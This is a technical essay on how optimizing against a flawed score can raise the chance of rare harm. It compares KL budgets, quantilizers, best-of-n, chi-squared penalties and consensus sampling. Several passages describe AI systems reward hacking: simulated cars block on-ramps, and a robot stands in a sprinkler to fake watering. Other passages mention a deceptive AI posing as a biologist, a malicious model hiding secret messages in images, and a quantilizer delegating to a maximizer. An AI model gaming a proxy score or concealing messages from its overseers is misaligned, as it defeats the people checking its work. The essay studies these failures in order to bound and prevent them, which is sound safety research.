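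| KL budget (nats) | Largest possible probability of harm | Limit from Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0059 | 0.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 71% |
| 6 | 48% | none |
| 6.91 | 55% | none |
| 10 | 76% | none |

The clean cut-off at the top thousandth also has a KL divergence of 6.91 nats, but it cannot raise the probability of harm above 0.1%. To guarantee the same 0.1% limit with a KL budget alone, the engineer would have to set the budget at about 0.006 nats, more than a thousand times smaller. If she used only Pinsker's inequality to calculate the budget, she would have to set it at two millionths of a nat.

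Ziegler and colleagues used the budgets of 6 and 10 nats as targets. OpenAI reported that in its experiments, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. A divergence that is ordinary in practice could therefore make a one-in-a-million harm more likely than not. This is the worst case within the budget, and it doesn't mean that those models became harmful in this way.

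### An optimizer that reaches 55%

The 55% figure is not the result of a loose step in the proof, because some distribution attains it. That distribution makes every harmful output 550,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and every harmless output 0.45 times as likely. Harmful outputs then have a total probability of 0.55 and harmless ones 0.45. The divergence from the base is 0.55 × ln 550,000 + 0.45 × ln 0.45, which is 7.27 − 0.36, or 6.91 nats.

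A score with one flaw can produce this distribution. Suppose the scorer gives every harmless output 0 and mistakenly gives every harmful output 1. The reweighting formula then multiplies the weight of harmful outputs by e^(1/β), and with β at about 0.071 the result is the distribution above. An optimizer that maximizes this score under a KL ceiling of 6.91 nats also produces it, because no other distribution within the ceiling scores higher.

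Treating the divergence budget as a target to reach is more dangerous than fixing the penalty β, at least when scores have a known range. For scores with a range of M, the reweighting formula never multiplies any output's probability by more than e^(M/β). If developers hold β at 0.145 here, the multiplier is about 1,000, and the best distribution has a harm probability of 0.1% and a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. If they instead aim for a divergence of 6.91 nats and adjust β to get there, as Ziegler and colleagues did with their own targets, they will see a divergence far below the target and keep lowering β. By the time β has fallen by about half, to 0.071, the probability of harm is 55%.

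Training might not find the flaw. Two million samples from the base would contain about two harmful outputs on average, and a training run could easily fail to learn from them. The engineer can't rely on that failure, because she wants training to search better.

Developers usually average the KL divergence over many prompts, so a limit on the average also allows large divergences on some of them. Suppose a harm has a base rate of one in a million on every prompt. Making it certain on a given prompt requires a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or 13.82 nats. A model could cause the harm every time on half the prompts and leave its behavior unchanged on the other half, and its average divergence would be only 6.91 nats.

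### Which outputs a KL budget makes expensive

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how rare an output was under the base model, so limiting it is a good defense against extremely improbable outputs. Kwa and colleagues searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base model, Llama 2 Chat. They calculated that a model that returned this string just 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, with almost no gain in average reward, so a KL penalty would discourage the model from returning it.

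The harmful outputs in the verified pool, by contrast, are ordinary enough that the generator produces one in every million samples, and they have passed a formal check. An optimizer could return one of them every time with a divergence of slightly more than 13.35 nats from the base.

The logarithm also limits how much a safer base helps. Suppose the engineer improves the generator until the base rate of harm is one in a billion. Under a clean cut-off at the top thousandth, the largest possible probability of harm also falls a thousandfold, to one in a million. Under a KL budget of 6.91 nats, it falls only from 55% to 36.5%.

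### What the same budget allows in benefit

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits how much any quantity, including the score, can rise on average. Mroueh uses it to bound the benefit of optimization when the score is sub-Gaussian under the base, which means roughly that its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution. The expected score can then rise by at most σ√(2D), where σ measures the score's spread. If the score is exactly normal, the reweighted distribution reaches this limit.

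This explains why experimenters had found that reward during training rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, a question Korbak and colleagues had left open. Mroueh concludes that a better algorithm cannot make a sub-Gaussian score rise faster than the square root. Only a base distribution with more frequent high scores could allow that. With a budget of 6.91 nats, the limit is 3.7 standard deviations.

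The bound holds in both directions, so if true quality is also sub-Gaussian under the base, its average can't fall by more than the same formula allows. The bound is useful for average quality but far too loose for a rare catastrophe, as the running example showed.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling stays within a KL budget without any training, and the formula for its divergence, quoted earlier, takes little work to derive. Let u be an output's score quantile, the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. When scores vary continuously, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base. The best of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. The density of the best draw is the derivative of this, n u^(n−1), and the density under the base is 1. The density ratio is therefore

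Q(x)/P(x) = n u^(n−1).

The ratio is n for the very top score and smaller everywhere else. Its logarithm is ln n + (n−1) ln u, and the average of ln u under the selected distribution is −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

KL(Q‖P) = ln n − (n−1)/n.

To reach the 10 nats that OpenAI reached with reinforcement learning, n would have to be about 60,000.

For a finite set of outputs, the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, and it overstates the divergence most when the draws often repeat. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that if no output has a base probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 1,000, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no output is more likely than about five in a billion. Long texts usually meet that condition, but short answers often don't. When the researchers asked the language model Gemma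 9B for the capital of France, the formula was already well above the true divergence at around 20 draws.

One proposed estimate of the divergence uses the base probability p of the output that selection returned. The estimate agrees with the usual formula when p is far below 1/n and levels off near log(1/p) when p is far above 1/n. The usual formula is an upper bound on the divergence, so it errs on the cautious side when used for a safety limit. Mroueh extends this bound to infinite sets of outputs and to cases in which several outputs share a score, under a condition on how scores and outputs are related.

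*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* also analyzes a rule that keeps drawing until an output passes a fixed score threshold. The engineer could use this rule to sample from the top thousandth. As with any hard cut-off, the divergence is ln(1/w), where w is the share of the base distribution that passes. She can estimate this without knowing w. If the first output to pass comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals the divergence on average.

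At the same KL divergence from the base, best-of-n beats a fresh draw from the base slightly more often than the threshold rule does. With about 2,700 draws, best-of-n has a divergence of 6.91 nats, the same as keeping the top thousandth, and loses to a fresh draw 0.037% of the time, against 0.05% for the threshold rule. But best-of-n can make an output up to 2,700 times as likely, compared with at most 1,000 times for the threshold rule, so it permits almost three times as much harm.

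Both methods are still far safer than their divergence alone would imply. The best of 1,000 draws has a KL divergence of 5.91 nats, and some distributions with that divergence have a harm probability of 48%. But best-of-1,000 can return a harmful output only if at least one of the 1,000 draws is harmful, which has a probability of at most 1,000 times one in a million, or 0.1%. This bound holds for any score, with or without ties, and doesn't rely on the KL divergence.

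## Third view: limit how much any single output may be favoured

Best-of-1,000 sampling never makes an output more than 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around this kind of cap and called it a quantilizer. She was worried about agents that maximize a flawed goal. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that has no reason to avoid causing a stock market crash because its only task is to make money on the market.

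A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. When q = 1, it matches the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to outputs that the base can produce. Sometimes the cut-off falls in the middle of an output's probability. In the five-output example with q = 10%, outputs d and e together have a base probability of only 4%, so the other 6% comes from c. Dividing by q gives e a probability of 5%, d 35% and c 60%. Outputs d and e are then ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and c is 3.75 times as likely.

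### Why harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q

By construction, Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for every output. Harm c(x) is never negative, so multiplying both sides by it and adding over all outputs gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] / q.

In the running example, the bound limits the probability of harm to 0.1%. The probability reaches this limit only if every harmful output is in the top-scoring thousandth. If harm is unrelated to the score, the probability stays at one in a million.

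The bound uses only the average harm under the base, so individual harms can be arbitrarily large as long as that average is finite. If the one-in-a-million harm costs a billion dollars, the expected loss rises from $1,000 to at most $1 million. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay about language models as base distributions, wrote that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper bound, but a finite average is enough. The proof also requires that costs are never negative, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

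### No other rule earns a higher score with the same guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best rule of its kind. In the proof, an adversary sees the selected distribution and then decides which outputs are harmful, subject to a fixed average harm under the base distribution. The adversary maximizes expected harm by putting all the harm on the output with the largest density ratio. If that ratio is t, expected harm is t times the base rate. A rule that guarantees at most 1/q times the base-rate harm, however the adversary assigns it, must therefore keep every density ratio at or below 1/q.

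A quantilizer achieves the highest expected score possible under that cap by working down the ranking and giving each output 1/q times its base probability until the total reaches one. The best of 1,000 draws has the same cap but puts some of its probability on lower-ranked outputs. On average it returns an output about a thousandth of the way down the ranking, twice as far down as the quantilizer's average.

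The same adversary defeats agents that weigh score against ordinariness and return the single output with the best total. Carey points out that their losses have no limit when the number of possible actions is large. An agent that always returns an output with a base probability of one in a billion makes that output a billion times as likely. The KL penalty used in training language models instead applies to the whole distribution, so its ideal solution spreads probability over many outputs.

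### A quantilizer is only as safe as its base

Taylor had in mind a base distribution of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. An AI system asked to reduce cancer rates could succeed by making some other fatal disease more common. People almost never do this, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either, even if its flawed score ranked the plan first.

She also answered an objection to an older idea, the satisficer, which accepts any result above some threshold. The objection is that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since a maximizer would easily clear the threshold. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will avoid this if its base distribution makes delegating to a maximizer "bizarre". This is a slight overstatement, because if the base delegates once in a million times, a quantilizer that samples from the top thousandth could delegate up to once in a thousand. Whether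 delegation is bizarre also depends on the base. If people in the data hand work to powerful optimizing software once in a thousand times, the cap allows the quantilizer to do so every time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a natural base today, a language model trained on human text and prompted to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. A single draw is then about as safe and as capable as such a person. Asking for an exceptionally capable person makes the output more useful but also raises the base rate of harm, before any selection. Searching through many draws brings up rarer characters, perhaps including a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. The essay concludes that a quantilizer becomes more capable than its base only by becoming more dangerous. It also needs many draws, about 1,000 for ten bits of selection and about a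 million for twenty.

According to one reply to the essay, quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the base distribution. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not guarantee less harm than the base causes. According to the same reply, the larger danger is an unsafe base distribution, which no choice of q can fix.

*Quantilization*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter called training a quantilizer an open problem. The engineer with the verified pool doesn't need to train one, because she can use the threshold rule, which takes 1,000 draws on average. Training becomes necessary when q is so small that she could never draw enough samples.

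### Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee

Taylor found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. If half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good that the score doesn't count and the other half do 1,000 units of harm, the average value under the base distribution is zero. A quantilizer with q = 1/2 could select exactly the harmful half and do 1,000 units of harm every time.

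Carey's robust reward problem makes the role of such assumptions precise. An output's true value is its score plus a hidden reward that the agent never sees. The agent knows a range that contains the hidden reward, and knows that the hidden reward averages at least −h under the base, for some small h. Carey's base consists of human demonstrations, and the bound reflects the idea that a teacher who forgets to state a requirement will still mostly meet it when demonstrating the task. The best strategy maximises expected true value in the worst case consistent with these facts.

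The example with five outputs shows how much the range matters. Let h be 0.005, the base-rate harm in that example. The table gives the true value each strategy can guarantee.

| Possible hidden reward | Imitate the base | Quantilize, top fifth | Always return the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| At least −1 | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0 |
| At least −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
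| No limits | 0.30 | none | none |

In the first row, the score may overrate an output but never underrates it. This is Taylor's setting, in which everything the score leaves out is harm. The quantilizer has an expected score of 0.83 and can lose at most h/q, or 0.025. Always returning e, which is 200 times as likely as under the base, can lose a full unit. Carey restates Taylor's result that some quantilizer always has the best guarantee here, and extends it to hidden rewards with a positive ceiling B. The largest possible hidden loss is then

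h/q + B(1−q)/q.

The second term can be very large. With q at one in a thousand, a ceiling of 1 adds 999 units to the possible loss. This happens if 99.9% of outputs are 1 unit better than their scores suggest and the top-scoring thousandth are 999 units worse, which averages to zero under the base distribution. The 0.1% limit therefore requires the engineer to know the base rate of harm on its own. Knowing that verified outputs are fine on average isn't enough, because good effects can offset bad ones in that average.

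In the second and third rows, losses are bounded but hidden benefits are not. This might be true of a program in a sealed test environment, if the worst it can do is waste a day and the best is make a discovery nobody thought to score. Quantilizing is a poor compromise here because it may discard the outputs that have the hidden benefits. If c, d and e each have a hidden reward of −1, and a and b each have +0.244, the base average is −0.0048, which is within the limit, but the quantilizer loses 1 every time. The top scorer can lose no more than that and has a higher score, while imitation keeps the hidden benefits.

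Carey concludes that the best guarantee comes from either optimizing or imitating, depending on the numbers. As written, the theorem is that no strategy can guarantee more than either of them. The proof supports the weaker claim that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of the two, which is enough for the conclusion.

If hidden losses and gains are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. Any other strategy makes some output more likely than the base does and another less likely. An adversary can give the first a huge hidden loss and the second a hidden gain that balances it under the base, which makes the strategy's expected loss arbitrarily large. This case fits open-ended tasks whose effects may be vast and long-lasting. However, it is a worst case, and in Carey's experiments quantilizers outperformed pure optimizers even when the quantilizers had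 no guarantee.

### The same cap in copyright

Developers want language models to learn from copyrighted works without reproducing them. To establish infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned these two conditions into a limit on density ratios. For each copyrighted work, the base is a "safe" model trained without access to it. They call a model k-near access-free if its divergence from the safe model is at most k bits for every work and every prompt. With max-divergence as the measure, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model, so

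probability of copying the work ≤ 2^k × probability that the safe model copies it by chance.

The proof is the same as for the quantilizer. The bound is useful when the safe model is very unlikely to produce the text by accident, as should be the case for a long text it has never seen. If the prompt contains the text and asks for a copy, the bound gives no protection, because the safe model would comply too. Vyas and colleagues consider that reasonable because the user is responsible for the copy, as when someone pastes text into a word processor.

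They also give a version for KL divergence, which requires the log density ratio to usually be close to its average. The probability that it isn't is added to the bound. The optimizer that reached a 55% chance of harm under a KL budget never meets this condition, because its log ratio is 13.2 nats for harmful outputs and −0.8 for harmless ones, while the average is 6.91.

One way to build a near access-free model assumes that each protected work appears only once in the training data. Splitting the data in half and training a model on each half then ensures that, for any protected work, at least one model was trained without it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. No output can then be more than 1/Z times as likely as under either original model. Suppose each model reproduces a different memorized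 work half the time and the two otherwise agree. Taking the minimum removes both memorized works and makes Z one half, so no output is more than twice as likely as under either original model, which is a limit of 1 bit.

A second method draws outputs from an existing model and rejects any whose density ratio to a safe model is above 2^k. If a share ν of the draws passes, no output ends up more than 2^k/ν times as likely as under the safe model. The engineer could use the same filter on an optimizer someone else trained, provided she can compute each output's probability under both the optimizer and the safe model. With a limit of 1,000, the filter would reject every harmful output of the 55% optimizer and pass the remaining 45%. She could guarantee that the probability of harm is at most 0.22% without knowing which outputs were harmful.

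*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. The limit applies to one prompt at a time, so a user can extract k bits of the training data with each prompt in a fixed series. For some training algorithms, the combined model also returns a whole work in response to a single prompt that describes the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

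The minimum rule permits this when the two models barely overlap. If one model always recites the work and the other spreads its probability thinly over all possible texts, the work is the only text that both can produce, and dividing by Z raises its probability to one. The inequality still holds, but the factor 1/Z is extremely large. A verified pool has the same weakness, because a base rate of one in a million protects the engineer only if it holds for the prompt she is using.

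Cohen also reviews legal and practical objections. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that copying a work does not become more lawful just because you would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Other critics doubt that developers can remove enough duplicates from a large model's training data. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) questions the whole approach and groups near access-freeness with differential privacy, which limits how much any one item of training data can affect the trained model.

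Cohen's alternative requires that users who would be unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without it remain unlikely to copy it using the real model. This requirement covers everything they do with the model, not just one prompt. Cohen proves that differentially private training meets the requirement if the training data contains no duplicated copyrighted content.

### When nobody knows which model is safe

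Quantilizers and near access-free models both need a trusted base. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume only that s of the models in a group are safe, without knowing which ones. They focus on harms that inspection can't reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture.

Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it and computes the probability each model gives that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. Otherwise it tries again, and after R failed rounds it abstains. For example, a group might have two safe models that each give a harmful output a probability of one in a million, and a malicious model that gives it 0.9. The algorithm draws this output in about 30% of rounds but accepts it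 only about once in every 300,000 times it is drawn. Its chance of returning the output in any one round is therefore one in a million, the same as a safe model's.

For any set of unsafe outputs, Kalai and colleagues prove that

probability of an unsafe output ≤ R × average probability under the s safest models.

In each round, the chance of returning a given output is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it, which can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so R plays the role of 1/q. They also show that the other models have no more influence than an adversary doing best-of-R selection, who sees R independent draws from the safe models and either picks one or abstains.

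The safety bound holds even if the models have nothing in common, but the algorithm might always abstain. To limit abstention, Kalai and colleagues need most of the models to be safe and the safe ones to overlap, meaning they give substantial probability to the same outputs. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, each round has at least a 10% chance of success. The chance of abstaining is at most 35% after ten rounds and 1% after 44. If the average risk is one in a million, the risk with 44 rounds is at most 44 in a million.

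The engineer could use consensus sampling, which doesn't select for high scores, to supply the base distribution for a quantilizer. If each round succeeds at least 10% of the time and she starts again after every abstention, an unsafe output is at most ten times as likely as under the average safe model. Keeping the top thousandth multiplies that bound by 1,000, so the limit on harm is 1%, instead of the 0.1% she would have if she knew which model to trust.

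Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts when it had one round and on none when it had four. They call this a sanity check because the hostile source was deliberately simple.

The overlap between language models, even harmless ones, may shrink exponentially with the length of the output, so the method suits short or tightly constrained answers better than long texts. It also gives little protection against prompts that make most of the models misbehave in the same way.

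*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that abstains less often. It stores the rejected candidates and, after the last round, tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of them. The proof above doesn't cover outputs returned this way. If the models don't overlap at all, the algorithm rejects every candidate and, depending on the coin toss, can then return one that only the malicious model would have produced.

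## Fourth view: match the divergence to what is known about harm

On the fourth view, the right divergence depends on how much people know about extreme harm. A cap on the density ratio and a KL budget are at opposite ends of a range of Rényi divergences. The cap bounds harm using only the average harm under the base distribution. The KL budget is more permissive, but it lets the probability of harm reach 55% in the running example. If people can show that extreme harm is very rare under the base distribution, they can use a looser limit on the density ratio.

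### Why each divergence needs a different fact about harm

Expected harm under Q is the average, under P, of the harm c times the density ratio r. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of such a product using the average of a power of each factor. For any order α above 1, let b = α/(α−1). Then

E_P[c r] ≤ ( E_P[r^α] )^(1/α) × ( E_P[c^b] )^(1/b).

Averaging r^α under P is the same as averaging r^(α−1) under Q, and by the definition of the Rényi divergence D_α, that average is e^((α−1)D_α). Substituting this and collecting the exponents gives

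E_Q[c] ≤ ( e^(D_α) × E_P[c^b] )^(1/b).

As the order of the divergence falls, the power of harm that must have a finite average rises. At infinite order, b is 1, so only harm itself needs a finite average, and the result is the quantilizer's bound. Order 2 requires squared harm to have a finite average, and order 1.5 requires the same of cubed harm.

KL divergence needs a separate argument because, as α approaches 1, b grows without limit and the right-hand side approaches the largest possible harm, so the bound is no help. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality covers this case, using the average of e^(λc) instead of the average of a power of c. The KL divergence is the average under P of r ln r, and r ln r grows only a little faster than r. A limit on the divergence therefore still allows very large density ratios, and the bound holds only if large harms are exponentially rare.

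Two losses that each average $1,000 under the base distribution show the difference. One is a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $10 million, and the other is a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion. The table gives the largest expected loss that a budget of 6.91 nats allows.

| Divergence limited | $10 million, one in 10,000 | $1 billion, one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | $1 million | $1 million |
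| Rényi divergence of order 2 | $3.2 million | $32 million |
| KL divergence | $8 million | $550 million |

Only the average loss matters under the cap, so the two losses are equally dangerous. The rarer, larger loss is more dangerous under the other budgets.

The same reasoning gives a rule for choosing the order. Suppose the probability of harm above a level t falls in proportion to 1/t^k. The average of c^b is then finite only if b is below k, so the order must be above k/(k−1). Any order above 1.5 gives a bound when k = 3, but the order must be above 3 when k = 1.5. As k approaches 1, the required order grows without limit, and only the cap still gives a bound. A KL budget gives no bound for any k.

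### The running example at 6.91 nats

When harm either happens or doesn't, c is 0 or 1 and every power of it is the same. The bound for a harmful set of outputs A becomes

Q(A) ≤ ( e^(D_α) P(A) )^((α−1)/α).

If P(A) is one in a million and the budget is 6.91 nats, the quantity in the outer brackets is one in a thousand. At order 2, the bound is the square root of that, or 3.2%.

| Divergence limited | Average of harm that must be finite | Largest probability of harm | Increase over the base rate |
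|---|---|---|---|
| KL | e^(λc), for some positive λ | 55% | 550,000 times |
| Order 1.5 | c³ | 9.8% | 98,000 times |
| Order 2 | c² | 3.2% | 32,000 times |
| Order 3 | c^1.5 | 1.0% | 10,000 times |
| Max-divergence | c | 0.1% | 1,000 times |

Some optimizer reaches each of these probabilities. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that grouping outcomes together never increases a Rényi divergence. So the worst optimizer for a given budget multiplies the probability of every harmful output by one number and the probability of every harmless output by another.

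A safer base also lowers the limit on harm more at higher orders. If the base rate falls to one in a billion, the order-2 limit falls 32-fold, to 0.1%. The same change lowers the limit a thousandfold under the cap and only slightly under the KL budget.

For order 2, there is a more precise version in terms of the chi-squared divergence. The density ratio averages 1 under P, so the increase in expected harm is

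E_Q[c] − E_P[c] = E_P[ (r − 1)(c − E_P[c]) ].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality with α = 2, then gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] + σ √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of harm under P. In the running example this is again 3.2%, but for small budgets it is much tighter than the Hölder version, which gives 0.1% even when Q and P are identical. To guarantee a harm probability of at most 0.1%, the engineer could allow a chi-squared divergence of about 1, or 0.69 nats of order-2 divergence. That is a tenth of the budget she could allow under a cap and more than a hundred times what she could allow under KL.

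An optimizer that meets a cap of 6.91 nats also meets a budget of 6.91 nats at every lower order, so the engineer can use whichever bound on harm is smallest. If verified outputs do 1 unit of harm on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the cap alone limits expected harm to 1,000 units. The chi-squared bound limits it to 33 for the same optimizer, so knowing the standard deviation can help even an engineer who already uses a quantilizer.

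### A bound based on correlation

The average of harm squared is hard to know when nobody can list the harms. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) replaces it with an assumption about how well the score correlates with what people want. The paper covers agents that act over many steps by following a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The base distribution is the occupancy measure of a base policy, which is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits over time, with later steps weighted less.

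They define a proxy as a score that has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes scores that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and agents that are mediocre but better than the base policy. The proxy and the true reward may disagree completely in states the base policy rarely visits.

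The proof applies the chi-squared bound to the part of the proxy that the correlation leaves unexplained. Let S and T be the proxy and the true reward, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base. The difference S − ρT has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ², so optimization can raise its average by at most √((1−ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives

E_Q[T] ≥ ( E_Q[S] − √((1−ρ²)χ²) ) / ρ.

If the right-hand side is positive, the agent is better than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train agents to maximize the proxy minus a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

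The guarantee weakens quickly as selection gets stricter. Suppose the proxy follows a normal distribution and its correlation with the true reward is 0.9. Keeping the top fifth raises the proxy by 1.40 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59. Keeping the top twenty-fifth guarantees only 0.02. At the top thousandth, the proxy gain is 3.37 but the guaranteed minimum is −11.6, because even a correlation of 0.9 is consistent with a very low true reward in the few highest-scoring cases.

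Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case. Writing G for the proxy gain E_Q[S], they find that the true gain is at least

ρG − √(1−ρ²) √(χ² − G²).

For the top fifth, this raises the guarantee from 0.59 to 0.64, and for the top thousandth, from −11.6 to −10.7. Both bounds turn positive when G² exceeds (1−ρ²)χ², so the sharper formula gives a better estimate of the gain but doesn't certify any additional policy as an improvement. With a normal proxy and a clean cut-off, G² is never more than 64% of χ², so if the correlation is below about 0.6, no cut-off can guarantee an improvement and only a gentler reweighting can.

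### Chi-squared against KL in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on five tasks in which training on the proxy alone leads to reward hacking. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and the trained cars block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political damage from lockdowns. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the proxy gives the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. In a language model task, the proxy is the score from a small reward model, and a larger reward model evaluates the trained model. In a simple grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can instead stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered to it.

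They compared KL and chi-squared penalties and applied each in two ways. The first, which developers of language models use, penalizes differences in the actions the agent takes in a given state. The second penalizes differences in the occupancy measure, which also covers the states the agent reaches. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

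| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as for actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as for actions | 9.17 |

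Chi-squared on occupancy beats KL on occupancy in all four tasks where they differ. But in the glucose task, nearly all the improvement comes from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, and the choice of divergence adds little. For the language model, chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone.

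The glucose task also shows why occupancy matters. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but over time the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a language model that gives a single answer to a prompt, penalizing divergence in actions is equivalent to penalizing divergence in occupancy.

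Liu and colleagues raise two objections to these experiments. First, the penalty strength was chosen by looking at the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Second, the method estimates density ratios with another neural network, which they found had too little training. As a result, some agents still visited states that the base policy never reaches, where the bound doesn't apply. Training the network more greatly reduced those visits. Their own method trains the agent against the worst reward function consistent with the assumed correlation, and it achieved better worst-case reward than the original method. Because it was trained to improve worst-case reward, this result is weaker evidence about performance on the true reward, where the methods were closer.

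### When the base policy is poor

A penalty for leaving the base policy is most useful when the base policy is already good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that it often isn't and propose correcting the proxy instead. Their method trains an agent on the proxy, collects preferences between the agent's runs and the base policy's, learns a correction to the proxy from those preferences, and repeats. The method favors small corrections, especially ones that lower the reward for bad behavior.

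They tested it on the four tasks above that don't involve language models, using the best-performing divergence penalties from Laidlaw and colleagues as a baseline. The repaired proxies led to higher true reward than the penalties did. The method still matched or beat every baseline when the base policy was random, where a divergence penalty would help little because it would keep the agent close to random behavior.

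The repair method has an advantage in this comparison because it uses new information about the true reward and the penalty doesn't. The answers also came from a simulation based on the true reward, not from people. In the glucose task, training for longer on the repaired proxy eventually made performance worse, so optimization still needs a limit after repair. The engineer with the verified pool has a further difficulty, because she would need to recognize harmful outputs to correct the score.

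### Chi-squared penalties for language models

Reward models have a similar problem with rare outputs. People fit a reward model to outputs from the base distribution, so its error is small on average there but may be large on outputs the base rarely produces. Let ε² be its average squared error under P. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error under Q is at most ε√C, where C, the coverage coefficient, is the average density ratio under Q. C equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, and for the top thousandth C is 1,000.

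*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method, χPO, on this bound. χPO modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO has a built-in KL penalty that comes from the logarithm of the density ratio r. χPO replaces ln r with r + ln r, which adds a chi-squared penalty.

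The extra term lowers the limit on density ratios. If rewards have a range of R and the penalty has strength β, the ideal distribution under χPO makes no output more than 1 + R/β times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Under KL alone, the limit is e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. A chi-squared penalty of fixed strength therefore also provides the quantilizer's guarantee, and its limit is much less sensitive to mistakes in β. Halving β raises a limit of 1,000 to about 2,000 under χPO, but to a million under KL.

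In one of their examples, a dataset has n comparisons, and two outputs are so rare that it may contain neither. One is excellent and the other is worthless, but the reward model ranks the worthless one higher. A safe output of middling quality has probability 1/2 under the base distribution. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.032, the KL penalty gives the worthless output a probability above 99.9%, while χPO keeps it below 2%. A larger β would protect the KL method, but the method would then learn little from the rewards.

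Huang and colleagues prove that the true reward of a model trained with χPO falls short of that of any chosen comparison policy by at most a constant times

√( C ln(N/δ) / n ),

where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, N is the number of models that training can choose from and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Matching a policy with a coverage coefficient of 1,000 thus takes 1,000 times as many comparisons as matching the base. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well the base covers other policies, whereas DPO can fail because of a single badly covered one.

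The theorem assumes that the odds of people preferring one answer to another depend only on the difference in reward, that the set of available models includes the ideal one, and that the rewards implied by those models are bounded. The constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Choosing the best β requires knowing C, and if C is unknown, the guarantee has C in place of √C.

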